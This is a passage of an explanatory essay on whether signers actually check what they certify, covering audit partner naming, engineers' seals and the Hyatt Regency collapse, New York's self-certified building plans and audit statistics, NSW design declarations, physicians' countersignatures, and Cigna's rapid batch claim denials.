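Publicly naming the lead partner could also make that partner more careful but other people at the firm less careful, leaving audit quality much the same. Basu and Shekhar model this in *What's in a Name? Reputation and Monitoring in the Audit Market* (2018). When outsiders know only the firm's name, a bad audit damages every partner's reputation, so partners have a reason to monitor each other. Naming the lead partner shifts most of the damage to that person, which weakens the others' incentive to monitor.

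Suppose a failed audit costs a firm's ten partners $1 million in lost reputation. If the lead partner doesn't sign by name, each partner loses $100,000. A personal signature might shift the loss to $910,000 for the lead partner and $10,000 for each of the other nine. The lead partner then has about nine times as much reason to check the work, but the others have less. If a second look takes $2,000 worth of a colleague's time and has a 5% chance of preventing the failure, it saves that colleague $5,000 on average without the signature but only $500 with it, so the colleague would skip it. Whether the signature improves the audit depends on how many problems those second looks would have caught.

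Basu and Shekhar suggest that firms could restore the incentive to monitor by changing how partners share rewards and penalties, or that regulators could do more of the monitoring. Higher audit fees could also help, because they give all the partners more to lose. In the British study, fees and apparent quality rose together, which is consistent with the model but also with the simpler explanation that auditors charged for extra work.

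*Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, by Deng, Kim and Ye, describes a different problem with naming the partner publicly. In the model, a firm has two partners, one with a better reputation, and two clients, one with complex accounts and one with simple accounts. The firm would normally give the complex client to the better partner. But if the partner's name is public, a successful audit of that client advertises the partner to other employers, and the firm may have to pay more to keep them. If outside offers are likely enough, the firm does better by giving the complex client to the weaker partner, even though the audit suffers.

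If partners bid for clients themselves, the better partner still gets the complex client, but both cut their fees in the first period to compete for the publicity. Fees rise in the second period, and clients pay more in total.

Deng and colleagues assume that partners never shirk, so their model can't show whether naming partners publicly makes anyone check more. The PCAOB had punished firms for putting unqualified partners in charge of audits, and it expected public naming to discourage this. Form AP now records which partner led each audit, so researchers could test whether firms moved their best partners away from difficult clients after 2017. They would need a measure of each partner's ability from before the rule, when the names were mostly known only inside the firms.

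## Do engineers check what they seal?

New York City has some of the best direct evidence on whether professionals check what they sign. It lets architects and engineers certify that their own building plans are legal, and city staff then audit some of them. For about two decades, these audits found mistakes in a large share of the plans. The published failure rate has since fallen to about 2%, but the city also changed how it counts failures, which plans it audits and how professionals file them, so the fall is poor evidence that signers became more careful.

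Researchers studying executives and audit partners mostly have to use share prices and accruals to infer how carefully the signers checked. An examiner can compare a building plan directly with the building code before anything has gone wrong.

### What a seal asserts

An engineer's seal is a physical or electronic stamp that identifies a licensed engineer. A typical seal law, the Missouri Revised Statutes' *Personal seal, how used, effect of* (2005), requires architects, engineers and surveyors to seal all final plans, specifications and reports that they prepared or that others prepared under their "immediate personal supervision". The law also makes them personally responsible for the contents.

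An engineer who seals a document therefore vouches for it and for their own part in producing it. This is a stronger claim than an officer makes in a Sarbanes–Oxley certificate, which states that the officer reviewed the report but not that they supervised the people who wrote it. Engineers call the required involvement responsible charge, meaning direct control and personal supervision of the work. An engineer who only reviews the finished drawings doesn't meet this standard. According to NSPE, the engineer must be active from conception to completion, and must either make the engineering decisions or have authority over the people who make them.

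One reason to be this strict is that finished drawings leave out much of what a reviewer needs to know, although a careful review could still catch plenty of mistakes. Suppose a junior engineer designs a floor for ordinary offices, and the client mentions in a meeting that one room will hold a paper archive, which is far heavier. The drawings show beams that are strong enough for offices, and the calculations are correct for that load. An engineer who was at the meeting will spot the problem at once, while an outside reviewer may never learn about the archive. In the deterrence inequality, being involved from the start raises c, the share of errors that checking catches.

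Plan stamping is when an engineer seals plans they neither prepared nor supervised. For example, an unlicensed designer might draw a house and pay an engineer a small fee to seal the drawings. Plan stamping isn't quite the same as approving plans without checking them, though many plan stampers don't check anything.

The difference matters in *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent v. Missouri Board of Architects*. An architect refused to seal plans until the client paid an extra $17,000, so the client hired an engineer, Bruce Bird, instead. Bird had not supervised the architect's work, but he reviewed the plans, made the changes needed to get them approved, and sealed every page. Nobody claimed that the final plans were substandard, yet in 2003 the state licensing board sought to discipline Bird over the supervision requirement. Whether or not he met the seal law's requirements, Bird did not rubber-stamp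 the plans, because he examined and changed them before sealing them.

An engineer can also supervise a project for a year and then seal the last batch of drawings unread. That engineer may well have been in responsible charge, but rubber-stamped those drawings. Licensing boards have a practical reason to focus on supervision, because emails and timesheets can show who directed the work, while very little shows how carefully someone looked at a drawing. The responsible charge requirement now raises the question of whether an engineer can meet it for a design that an AI system drafted.

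### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways in the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, fell into the lobby, where 1,500 to 2,000 people had gathered. The collapse killed 114 people and injured at least 186, according to the Missouri Court of Appeals in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988).

The walkways crossed the lobby at the second and fourth floors, one directly above the other. In the original design, both hung from the same steel rods. Each rod ran from the ceiling, through a beam under the fourth-floor walkway, and down to a beam under the second-floor walkway. A nut on the rod held up each beam.

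A long rod with a nut partway up is awkward to make and install, because the nut has to travel along a screw thread to get there. The company making the steelwork proposed two shorter rods instead. One would run from the ceiling to the fourth-floor beam, and the other would hang from that beam and hold up the second-floor walkway.

Suppose each walkway puts a load of 10 tonnes on each set of rods. In the original design, the nut under the fourth-floor beam holds only the fourth-floor walkway, or 10 tonnes, because the rod carries the lower walkway's weight directly. In the new design, the lower walkway hangs from the fourth-floor beam, so the nut holds both walkways, or 20 tonnes. It is as if two people were holding a rope, and the lower one let go and hung from the other's ankles instead. The rope would carry the same weight, but the upper person's hands would carry twice as much.

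The total load on the ceiling also stayed the same, so someone who only added up the weight of the walkways would have found nothing wrong. Finding the dangerous connection required a short calculation that nobody did. Federal investigators later concluded that even the original connection would have held only about 60% of what the building code required, so a proper check of either version would have exposed the problem.

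Several people had reason to think someone else had checked the connection. Jack Gillum, head of the structural engineering firm GCE, sealed the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan ran the project there. The engineers maintained that fabricators customarily designed connections like this one. The fabricator took the connection on the engineers' drawings to be a finished design.

The engineers had another chance to catch the mistake when they received the shop drawings, in which a fabricator shows how it will cut and join each piece of steel. According to Structure magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, the court found that Duncan approved the change, recommended it to the architect and approved the shop drawings that included it, without confirming that it was acceptable. The court also found that Duncan never reviewed those drawings, although the firm's own policies required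 it.

The licensing board disciplined both engineers, and in 1988 the appeals court upheld its decision. The court found that Duncan had shown "conscious indifference" to a professional duty that an engineer cannot delegate, and it upheld the finding of gross negligence against Gillum. Structure magazine reports that Gillum had failed to make sure the designs were structurally sound before he sealed them, or that anyone reviewed the shop drawings adequately.

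A sealing engineer can let others calculate the connections, even under a duty that can't be delegated. Gillum could give that job to Duncan, but he couldn't escape discipline by saying it was Duncan's job or the fabricator's. The board also didn't have to prove that Gillum knew the connection was weak. Prosecutors in the HealthSouth case did have to prove knowledge on Richard Scrushy's part, partly because he faced prison rather than the loss of a licence.

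After 1988, engineers could have little doubt about their legal position. But the ruling is poor evidence that liability makes them check, because when GCE designed the walkways, Missouri's seal law already made engineers personally responsible for what they sealed. We also can't infer from one disaster how often engineers skip checks, because the public rarely hears about unchecked drawings that happen to be right. Measuring that requires checking plans that haven't failed.

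### How New York lets professionals certify plans

Anyone who wants to put up or substantially alter a building in New York needs a permit and must hire a licensed architect or engineer to prepare the plans. A city plan examiner normally reviews the plans before the city issues the permit. Since 1995, owners have been able to skip the full examination if the architect or engineer certifies that the plans comply with all the relevant laws.

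The New York City Department of Buildings sets out the current rules in *Buildings Bulletin 2025-005* (2025). The department's acceptance of a certified application has the same force as an approval after a full examination. The professional remains responsible for the design until the building work is formally complete. Professionals who misuse the programme can lose the right to certify plans, and the department can refer wrongdoing to prosecutors or the state body that disciplines licensed professionals.

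Certification became popular. Professionals certified 35% of permit applications in fiscal 2001 and 45% in fiscal 2010 (the city's fiscal year ends in June). From fiscal 2018 to 2022, certified jobs made up between 56% and 62% of jobs that received permits.

The programme also saved the city money. In 2008, the city's Independent Budget Office estimated that ending it would require 69 more staff and cost $7.5 million a year. Dividing that by the 27,166 certified applications in fiscal 2010 gives roughly $275 per application, which is small next to the cost of most building work.

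As a safeguard, the city's Department of Buildings had a policy of back-checking, which called for auditors to re-examine about 20% of certified applications soon after permits were issued. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Department of Buildings’ Controls over the Processing*, staff did this every week, and the work included confirming that applicants had supplied all the required documents. Some failures will therefore have involved paperwork rather than unsafe design.

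### What the auditors found

In fiscal 2001, the department's auditors found errors in 59% of the certified applications they examined, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Internal Audit Review of Professionally Certified Building Applications* (2003). Reviewers for the Comptroller, the city's financial watchdog, found errors in 67% of the 73 applications they examined. The department had already audited 25 of these, and in 14 it had missed problems that the Comptroller's reviewers found. The true error rate may therefore have been well above 59%, unless the Comptroller's reviewers were too strict.

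In 2008, the department checked 869 certified plans and raised objections to 727, or 84%. Insurance Journal's *‘Self-Certified’ NYC Building Plans Rife With Violations* (2008), which took the figures from the New York Post, reported that the plans broke zoning rules, which cover matters such as a building's height, bulk and use. The article doesn't explain how the department chose the 869 plans. If it picked ones that looked suspicious, 84% would be much too high an estimate for certified plans in general.

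If an application's objections are all minor, an auditor can conditionally accept it under the current rules. A revocation notice is more serious, because it warns that the city will cancel the permit unless the applicant resolves the objections. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Department of Buildings's Audit of Professionally Certified Building* (2011) cites the city's own statistics, which show that 20.1% of audited applications in fiscal 2010 had problems substantial enough to lead to a revocation notice.

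One figure counts objections and the other counts revocation notices, so the fall from 84% to 20% doesn't mean that plans improved. In a random sample of 50 audited applications from fiscal 2010, the Comptroller's auditors found 19 (38%) in which the applicant had to meet city staff to resolve objections. Objections were evidently much more common than notices, although a sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate of the difference.

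The department also did far fewer audits than its policy required. It selected 10,094 applications in fiscal 2010 but audited only 5,543, or 54.9%. Officials said auditors might skip some when they had too much work. If they tended to skip the complicated plans, the 20.1% could be too low. In Brooklyn and Queens, the department excluded new buildings and major alterations from the random audits and checked them only for zoning. The Comptroller considered the data too unreliable to establish how many applications the department should have audited.

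An error in a certified plan doesn't prove that the signer failed to check it. New York's zoning rules are complicated, and an architect could spend a day on them and still get something wrong. In 2003 the Comptroller suspected both lack of knowledge and lack of care, and recommended that the city make sure professionals knew enough to certify plans accurately and took enough care. Whatever the cause, owners and neighbours were relying on a signed statement that the plans complied with the law, and for a large share of plans that statement was wrong.

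### Why so many errors survived certification

New York's signers were far more likely to face an audit than American executives are to face a case over a false certificate. Even in fiscal 2010, when the department did only 54.9% of the required audits, it audited about 11% of the applications covered by the policy.

But an applicant who failed an audit usually just met the auditor, corrected the drawings and carried on. According to The Real Deal's *Buildings Department audits plunge as agency closes loophole*, professionals caught omitting or fudging information could claim it was an oversight, and usually kept the right to certify plans.

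The deterrence inequality shows why this might not be enough. Suppose 40% of plans contain an error serious enough to lead to a notice, and a thorough check would catch 80% of these errors and take $750 worth of the architect's time. If 11% of plans are audited and the auditors find every error, checking pays only if being caught costs the architect more than about $21,000. Attending a meeting and redrawing a staircase cost much less. An architect may save time by leaving some mistakes for the auditors to find, since most plans are never audited.

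In 2003 the department had no database that tracked audit results by applicant, so it couldn't easily tell careless architects from unlucky ones, even though a professional who was caught repeatedly should have faced much worse consequences. Eight years later, the Comptroller found that the department's data on certified applications was still missing some applicants' names and licence numbers.

Enforcement did get tougher at times. The Real Deal reported that at least 23 architects and engineers gave up their certification privileges in 2022 after the department accused them of breaking the programme's rules. Losing those privileges would be serious for someone whose clients expect quick permits, but 23 is a small number for a programme that handles more than 100,000 filings a year.

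### Why the failure rate fell to 2%

The New York City Department of Buildings reported that 45.3% of audits in fiscal 2022 led to revocation notices. The following year's report gave a failure rate of 3.6%, but most of that apparent improvement came from a change in the measure. The department also recalculated earlier years on the new basis, so the two measures can be compared directly for four years.

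| Fiscal year | Jobs audited (old measure) | Audits leading to revocation notices (old measure) | Jobs audited after approval (new measure) | Audits failed (new measure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 19.1% | 37.9% | – | – |
| 2019 | 13.4% | 41.1% | 20.5% | 7.1% |
| 2020 | 11.9% | 44.2% | 25.5% | 5.2% |
| 2021 | 7.8% | 28.8% | 23.3% | 6.4% |
| 2022 | 1.6% | 45.3% | 21.9% | 5.1% |
| 2023 | – | – | 23.8% | 3.6% |
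| 2024 | – | – | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| 2025 | – | – | 23.3% | 2.3% |

The failure rate for fiscal 2019 is 41.1% on the old measure and 7.1% on the new one. The architects, engineers and auditors were the same for both, so the gap can only come from what the department counted.

The new measure's lower failure rate seems to come from the audits it includes, not from a gentler definition of failure. The City of New York's *Indicator Definitions* counts an audit as failed if substantive objections about zoning, life safety or accessibility led to a revocation notice. That is close to what the old measure counted, so the new one must include many more audits that rarely lead to notices. In 2023, the department widened several of its other statistics to include later filings and amendments to approved plans, and it may have done the same here. An amendment that moves one door gives an auditor much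 less to object to than the plans for a whole building.

A rough calculation for fiscal 2019 fits this explanation. On the new measure, the department audited 20.5% of 118,139 certified jobs, or about 24,200, and 7.1% of those audits, about 1,700, were failures. If the same 1,700 failures made up 41.1% of audits on the old measure, that measure counted only about 4,200 audits. Adding 20,000 audits that found nothing serious would then cut the failure rate from 41.1% to 7.1% without any change in the plans. For fiscal 2022, however, the same calculation would require more certified jobs than the department counted, so the wider count can't be the whole explanation.

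The way the New York City Department of Buildings selects jobs for audit also changed. The old programme audits were meant to cover a representative sample of certified plans. The department put them on hold when it moved applications to a new online system, DOB NOW, which had no way to record audits. In its report on fiscal 2025, the department said these audits were still on hold, but that it had audited 23% of certified jobs after approval. It said zoning audits and "special audits" were continuing, but didn't explain how it chose the 23%. The 2.3% failure rate may therefore not be representative of certified plans in general.

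Zoning mistakes have also become less likely to show up in the failure rate. In testimony published as *DOB's processes for auditing professionally certified plans* (citymeetings.nyc, 2024), a city official said that staff now check the zoning of all certified new buildings, and of alterations that change a building's certificate of occupancy, before issuing a permit. If staff object, the applicant corrects the plans. A building that is one storey too tall would once have counted as a failed audit if an auditor picked it. Now staff should catch the mistake before approval, so it doesn't count as a failure, even though the architect was just as wrong to certify the plans.

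The filing software, DOB NOW, prevents some mistakes by itself. Under the old system, professionals sent in scanned documents and could leave important sections blank. DOB NOW doesn't accept applications with certain sections missing, and it offers only the options that suit the type of project. This improvement probably saves everyone time, but it doesn't require the architect to check the plans more carefully. If anything, the architect has slightly less reason to check them because errors are rarer.

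The new measure did fall from 7.1% in fiscal 2019 to 2.3% in fiscal 2025. The New York City Department of Buildings reported 2.2% for the first four months of fiscal 2026, with 23.9% of certified jobs audited. Better work by architects and engineers may explain some of the drop. But the representative audits are on hold, and earlier zoning checks and new software may also have lowered the rate, so we can't tell from these figures how much.

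### Are certified plans worse than ordinary ones?

The failure rate for certified plans is more informative when compared with the rate for ordinary plans. Licensed architects and engineers prepare those too, but they know an examiner will review them before the owner gets a permit. If certification makes people more careful, certified plans should contain fewer errors than ordinary plans do when the examiner first sees them.

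The city's management reports don't give the share of ordinary plans that draw objections. The closest figure is the number of reviews of plans resubmitted after the department disapproved them. In fiscal 2025, staff completed 153,551 first reviews in DOB NOW and 106,759 reviews of resubmitted plans, or about 70 for every 100 first reviews.

Examiners may have disapproved fewer than 70% of the plans. If every disapproved plan needed two resubmissions, the share would be 35%. On the other hand, the first reviews seem to include certified plans that never went through a full examination. In fiscal 2022, the department recorded 136,720 first reviews in DOB NOW for 138,231 filings, although professionals certified more than half of the jobs that got permits. If 56% of those first reviews were of certified plans, ordinary plans would have had about 60,000 first reviews and 75,128 reviews after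 resubmission, or 125 further reviews for every 100 first ones.

Objections to ordinary plans are common, and the department reported that an application typically spends three times as long with the applicant for corrections as it does with city staff. Architects and engineers may be leaving some of the checking to the examiner, much as Ana and Ben each left it to the other.

If examiners also objected to most ordinary plans, the 59% error rate that early audits found among certified plans might have been normal for architects and engineers in New York. But an examiner makes the applicant fix an ordinary plan before work starts. The department planned to audit only one certified plan in five, so most errors in those plans went unexamined.

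The department could test this cheaply by putting a random sample of certified plans through the ordinary examination, without telling the examiners which ones they were, and comparing their rate of objections with that of uncertified plans. If the certified plans did no better, that would be strong evidence that certifying didn't make the signers check more.

### Errors that the city doesn't look for

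A plan that passes an audit may still contain a dangerous structural mistake. The audits the Comptroller described in 2011 covered zoning, fire protection, escape routes, disabled access and fees, but didn't focus on whether the building would stand up.

On 11 December 2023, a corner of an occupied apartment building at 1915 Billingsley Terrace in the Bronx collapsed. Nobody died or was seriously injured. The owners had hired an engineer, Richard Koenigsberg, to inspect the façade and plan repairs. According to the City of New York (2024), Koenigsberg had treated a load-bearing column as non-structural in his drawings.

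The application skipped the full examination because Koenigsberg had certified it. But city officials told the council that a full examination wouldn't have caught the mistake either. Examiners concentrate on zoning, life safety and escape routes, and don't consistently review structural stability, so the engineer's own judgement was the only check on the column. The buildings commissioner said that someone would have had to stand at the site with the drawings to notice the error.

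Bronx Times' *Final report finds faulty engineering plans caused 1915 Billingsley Terrace building collapse* reports that the city fined the engineer, Koenigsberg, $10,000, imposed a two-year suspension from façade inspections, and referred the case to the state for possible further discipline. The suspension probably cost Koenigsberg more than the fine. Even so, the penalty was small compared with the harm a collapsing apartment building could cause.

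Koenigsberg may have looked carefully at the column and misjudged it, rather than signing without checking. If so, a heavier penalty might not have helped, but having a second engineer inspect the building might have.

On 1 July 2025, the city stopped letting professionals certify plans for underpinning, which extends a building's foundations deeper, or for the temporary supports that hold up the ground around an excavation. Mistakes in this work can damage the building next door, whose owner had no say in choosing the engineer.

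### Declarations in New South Wales

The Australian state of New South Wales introduced a similar signature in July 2021, after cracks forced residents out of two apartment towers in Sydney. Under the Design and Building Practitioners Act 2020, registered designers must declare that their designs comply with the national building code, and declare again when a regulated design changes. The builder must follow the declared designs and declare that the finished building also complies.

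At the Hyatt in Kansas City, the engineers approved a change to the connection without calculating its effect. New South Wales requires a new declaration for each change, so a registered designer there would have to sign a statement that the changed design complies. That makes it harder for the designer and the builder each to assume that the other has checked, though the designer could still sign without doing the calculation.

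A designer who fails to make a required declaration faces a fine of up to A$55,000, or A$165,000 for a company, according to the NSW Government's *How we audit design and building practitioners*. Designers must also carry insurance, which protects people who buy defective apartments but weakens the designer's reason to check the work, as it does for any insured signer.

The regulator, Building Commission NSW, audits designers and builders. Its software checks that the registration number on each design belongs to a registered person, which confirms who signed but not whether they looked at the design. Human auditors can assess whether the documents support the declaration, whether the designer took other people's designs into account, and whether the designer was reasonably competent and diligent. They can also refer technical questions to outside experts. These audits come closer to testing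 whether signers check the work than New York's checks for zoning violations do.

The regulator promises an annual report on the number of audits, what they covered and what they found. But its guide to the audits gives no results, so there is no failure rate in it to compare with New York's. The comparison would be difficult anyway, because the regulator picks designers and builders partly for having attracted complaints or worked on complex projects. A high failure rate among them wouldn't show how often an ordinary declaration is wrong.

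Some indirect evidence comes from Building Commission NSW's *2025 Strata Defects Survey* (2026), which surveyed the managers of jointly owned apartment buildings. They reported serious defects in 53% of buildings, about the same as in 2023. Defects were less common in newer buildings. Waterproofing defects affected 52% of buildings registered between 2018 and 2021, compared with 22% of those registered between 2022 and 2024. The figures for fire safety defects were 32% and 16%, and for structural defects 21% and 10%.

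This encouraging result can't all be credited to the declarations. Newer buildings have had less time to leak or crack. Some of those registered in 2022 must have been designed before declarations became compulsory, because apartment buildings take years to plan and build. Many waterproofing defects also come from poor work on site, which a designer's signature does little to prevent. And in 2020 the state gave its inspectors new powers over apartment buildings under a separate Act, which gave builders another reason to be careful.

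The state parliament's Public Accountability and Works Committee reviewed both Acts in November 2025. A 2026 bill would bring the rules on building approvals into a single law. It would largely keep the existing registration system, according to Smith and Godfrey-Hill in *Building (Approvals and Practitioners) Bill 2026 insights*. The regulator could test whether the declarations themselves help by re-examining a random sample of declared designs and comparing them with designs the same firms produced shortly before July 2021.

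## Do physicians read what they countersign?

American doctors often spend very little time on what they sign. Almost half the doctors in a national survey said they spent less than a minute on a Medicare form that is usually four or five pages long. At the insurer Cigna, the average time for one kind of refusal was 1.2 seconds, according to internal records. These figures measure the signer's time directly, unlike the research on executives, audit partners and engineers. Comparable timings don't seem to exist for supervisors who co-sign a colleague's notes.

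### What each signature asserts

In teaching hospitals, senior doctors co-sign the notes that trainees write about patients. They often add a sentence about their own part, such as that they examined the patient and agreed with the plan. Doctors also co-sign notes by nurse practitioners, nurses whose advanced training lets them diagnose patients and prescribe drugs.

A supervisor's liability comes mostly from being in charge, regardless of what they sign. Markowitz and Smith (2023), in *Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice and Patient Harm*, explain that where a state requires doctors to oversee nurse practitioners, a patient may be able to sue the supervising doctor over a nurse practitioner's mistake even if the doctor never met the patient. Doctors therefore don't protect themselves by leaving the note unread. Markowitz and Smith also cite a study of lawsuits against internal medicine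 doctors, in which failure to monitor subordinates such as nurses accounted for 13.5% of paid claims. Licensing boards, by contrast, generally don't hold one practitioner responsible for another's conduct.

Medicare, which mainly covers Americans aged 65 and over, won't pay an agency for the services in a plan of care until a doctor signs to certify that the patient needs them. Federal penalties for false certification mostly require knowledge or recklessness, so a doctor who is merely inattentive is unlikely to be penalized.

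Health insurers also need doctors' signatures. Many states require one of an insurer's own doctors, called a medical director, to review a case before the insurer refuses to pay for a treatment as medically unnecessary. By signing, the medical director asserts a medical judgement about a patient they have never met. If the judgement is wrong, the patient can appeal or sue the insurer, but the medical director may face no consequences. The two proposed class actions over Cigna's refusals name Cigna companies as defendants, not the doctors who signed.

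### The Medicare home health form

Medicare pays agencies to send nurses and therapists to patients who can't easily leave home. A nurse or therapist draws up a care plan covering up to 60 days, usually on form CMS-485, and the agency sends it to a doctor to certify, often by fax or post. In *Interactions Between Physicians and Skilled Home Health Care Agencies*, Boyd, Leff and colleagues (2018) asked a random national sample of 1,968 doctors, mostly in primary care, what they did with these plans. Of the 1,044 who replied, 1,005 treated patients. According to Lincoln Daily News, the figures on reading time come from the 720 who had certified at least one plan in the previous year.

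Of these physicians, 47% said they spent less than a minute reviewing the form before signing, and 21% said they spent at least two minutes. About 80% rarely or never changed an order on it, and almost as many rarely or never contacted the nurses or therapists with a question.

Boyd said on Eric Widera and Alex Smith's geriatrics podcast that the form is in very small type. If it contains 1,500 words, reading it at 250 words a minute would take six minutes. A doctor who knows the patient can skip a lot of it, but a minute leaves little time to check the medication list against the patient's records, especially as the form lists the drugs in no useful order.

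The doctors estimated their own reading times, and people rarely exaggerate their carelessness, so the true times may be even shorter. Widera admitted to having spent under a minute reading the form before signing. The 53% response rate could have biased the results in either direction, since busy doctors may have ignored the survey while doctors who disliked the form had a reason to answer.

The unchanged orders are weaker evidence that physicians approved plans without checking them, because most plans may have needed no changes. But Boyd cited earlier research showing that only two-thirds of Medicare patients had an ordinary appointment with a doctor while receiving this care. For some of the remaining third, the form may have been their doctor's main chance to notice a problem.

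Medicare pays doctors who bill for certifying a plan, but only about a third of those surveyed usually billed. Of those who did, 40% spent less than a minute on the form, compared with 55% of those who didn't. Payment may encourage a little more reading, but doctors who take the form seriously may also be more likely to bill for it.

Boyd opposed punishing doctors who signed quickly and thought more regulation could make the problem worse. The form doesn't show which nurse or therapist is seeing the patient, or how to reach them. Doctors asked for larger type, shorter orders and clear highlighting of important clinical information, which would make checking quicker and more likely to catch errors. Extra signatures would do neither, though some doctors apparently thought they were required. The American Medical Association's guide *How should physicians sign home care plan of care recertifications?*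 corrects the myth that Medicare requires a signature on every page.

### How long do supervisors look at a note?

Hospitals already have the data to check whether physicians read what they countersign. Nearly all electronic record systems keep an audit log of who opened each part of a patient's record, when, and what they changed. Lawyers can use these logs in malpractice cases, according to *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*. The log would show, for example, that a supervisor signed a three-page note four seconds after opening it.

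Researchers have used electronic health record logs to study how long doctors spend on patient records in general. *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians*, a commentary on one such study, notes that a senior doctor may only have to attest a note written by a trainee or another clinician, which lowers the average time per patient. It also warns that the logs don't record work done away from the screen.

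Log times would therefore need careful interpretation. A supervisor who examined the patient with the trainee an hour earlier might need only ten seconds to see that the note is right, because they already know the case, as an engineer in responsible charge knows the history of a design. A supervisor who never saw the patient could not check the note that quickly. A good study would record which supervisors had seen the patient. Researchers could also use logs to time doctors' approval of AI-drafted messages to patients.

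### What happened when states dropped the requirement

If doctors' oversight of nurse practitioners catches serious errors, patients should suffer more harm when a state stops requiring it. By 2023, 34 states had passed laws that let nurse practitioners work without a doctor's formal oversight. Markowitz and Smith measured the effect using malpractice payments and disciplinary actions recorded in a national database up to 2019.

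The method compares proportional changes. Suppose annual payments fall from 100 to 72 in states that drop the requirement and from 100 to 90 in states that don't. Dividing 0.72 by 0.90 gives 0.8, so the estimated effect of dropping the requirement is a 20% fall in payments.

The study found no increase in malpractice payments for nurse practitioners, or in disciplinary actions against them over safety or prescribing, after the supervision requirement ended. Malpractice payment rates for doctors fell by 21% to 24%, probably in part because patients no longer had a supervising doctor to sue. If so, the requirement had given patients a second person to sue without giving them much extra protection from errors.

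Malpractice payments are a crude measure of harm because many negligent mistakes never lead to a payment. Nurse practitioners may also have become more careful once they alone were liable, which could have hidden the loss of some useful checks by doctors. And a doctor can have a formal agreement to oversee a nurse practitioner but read very few of their notes. The study therefore tests the requirement as doctors practised it, which may be quite different from careful supervision.

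Markowitz and Smith cite a study by Kurtzman and colleagues that found similar results for more routine care. Nurse practitioners' patients in community health centres received advice on quitting smoking, treatment for depression, and statins for high cholesterol just as often whether or not the state required oversight.

MDedge, a news site for doctors, reports that the average payment in lawsuits against nurse practitioners rose by 10.5% between 2017 and 2022. American consumer prices rose by almost 20% over the same period, so the average payment fell in real terms. The increase is therefore not evidence that independence made nurse practitioners more dangerous.

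### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna listed the illnesses for which it would pay for certain tests and treatments. If the diagnosis on a bill didn't match the list, an algorithm selected the bill for refusal and sent it to a medical director, who could sign refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

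According to internal records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 payments this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At four minutes each, the refusals would have taken 20,000 hours.

In one case, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, who is a doctor himself. His own doctor had ordered it because of a suspected vitamin D deficiency, which the test confirmed. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previous record of a deficiency, though such a record would have been hard to get without a test. An outside doctor then read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

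PxDx made it worthwhile for Cigna to refuse small bills. A conventional refusal, with a nurse and a doctor reviewing the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often just paid. In 2014, it estimated that adding one nerve test to the PxDx list would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per refusal, less than a $300 review would have cost. The expense of a doctor's review had partly protected patients, and they lost that protection once a signature cost almost nothing.

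Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against a PxDx refusal, so most mistakes would never be found. ProPublica later reported that a congressional committee chair had raised concerns about the system, citing the success of about 80% of appeals against refusals in another part of Cigna's business. The error rate among all refusals was probably much lower, because patients are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

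Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed by both sides in one of the lawsuits, Cigna's lawyers said the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate. They said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal, and PxDx also sped up payment of valid claims.

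If the codes alone are enough to decide a claim, a doctor may not need to open the patient's file. But then the doctor's signature adds very little, because comparing a code with a list doesn't require medical training. The medical judgement went into writing the list, so it would make more sense for a doctor to certify the list and for Cigna to stop presenting each refusal as a doctor's decision.

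### A doctor who did check

Some of Cigna's medical directors also reviewed cases individually, after a nurse had recommended a refusal. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, who did this work for more than 15 years. Day read patients' records and found serious mistakes in the nurses' files. One file listed a newborn's mother as the patient. In another, the nurse recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck when the patient's injury was to the hip.

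Cigna's monthly spreadsheet for early 2022 listed a "handle time" of four minutes for a request for advance approval. Cigna called this an average, while Day and others understood it as a maximum. Day said some colleagues kept up by pasting in the nurse's wording and moving on, which they called "click and close". In October 2020, Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required faster work, and warned that Day could be fired for not meeting its terms. Day retired in 2022.

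Cigna described Day as a disgruntled former employee, said it didn't allow doctors to rubber-stamp refusals, and denied tying their pay to handle times. But Rucker and Armstrong also had emails, a recorded call and accounts from other former medical directors. In the recording, Day's supervisor acknowledged the concerns about quality but said Day's productivity had to go up soon.

Day's case includes specific errors that a signer caught in time, and such evidence of scrutiny is rare in other professions. It also shows how an employer can make checking riskier for the signer. The risks for Day included losing the job, and Day said nobody would tell medical directors how often patients overturned their decisions on appeal.

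### The lawsuits and the new state laws

Cigna's patients sued in California in July 2023. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) let part of the case continue. California allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse a request as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that its doctors made these decisions. Judge Dale Drozd held that, if the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request, they couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

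Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Judge Drozd also rejected Cigna's reading of its own health plans, under which an algorithm could decide claims "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At this stage, Drozd had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish how Cigna's doctors behaved. Drozd dismissed the patients' claims for the unpaid benefits.

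By August 2026, two of the original six named plaintiffs remained. In their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides said Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and proposed 29 October as the deadline for the patients to ask to represent a wider class. The existing schedule set the trial for November 2027. If the case gets that far, it could provide much better evidence of how long the doctors took.

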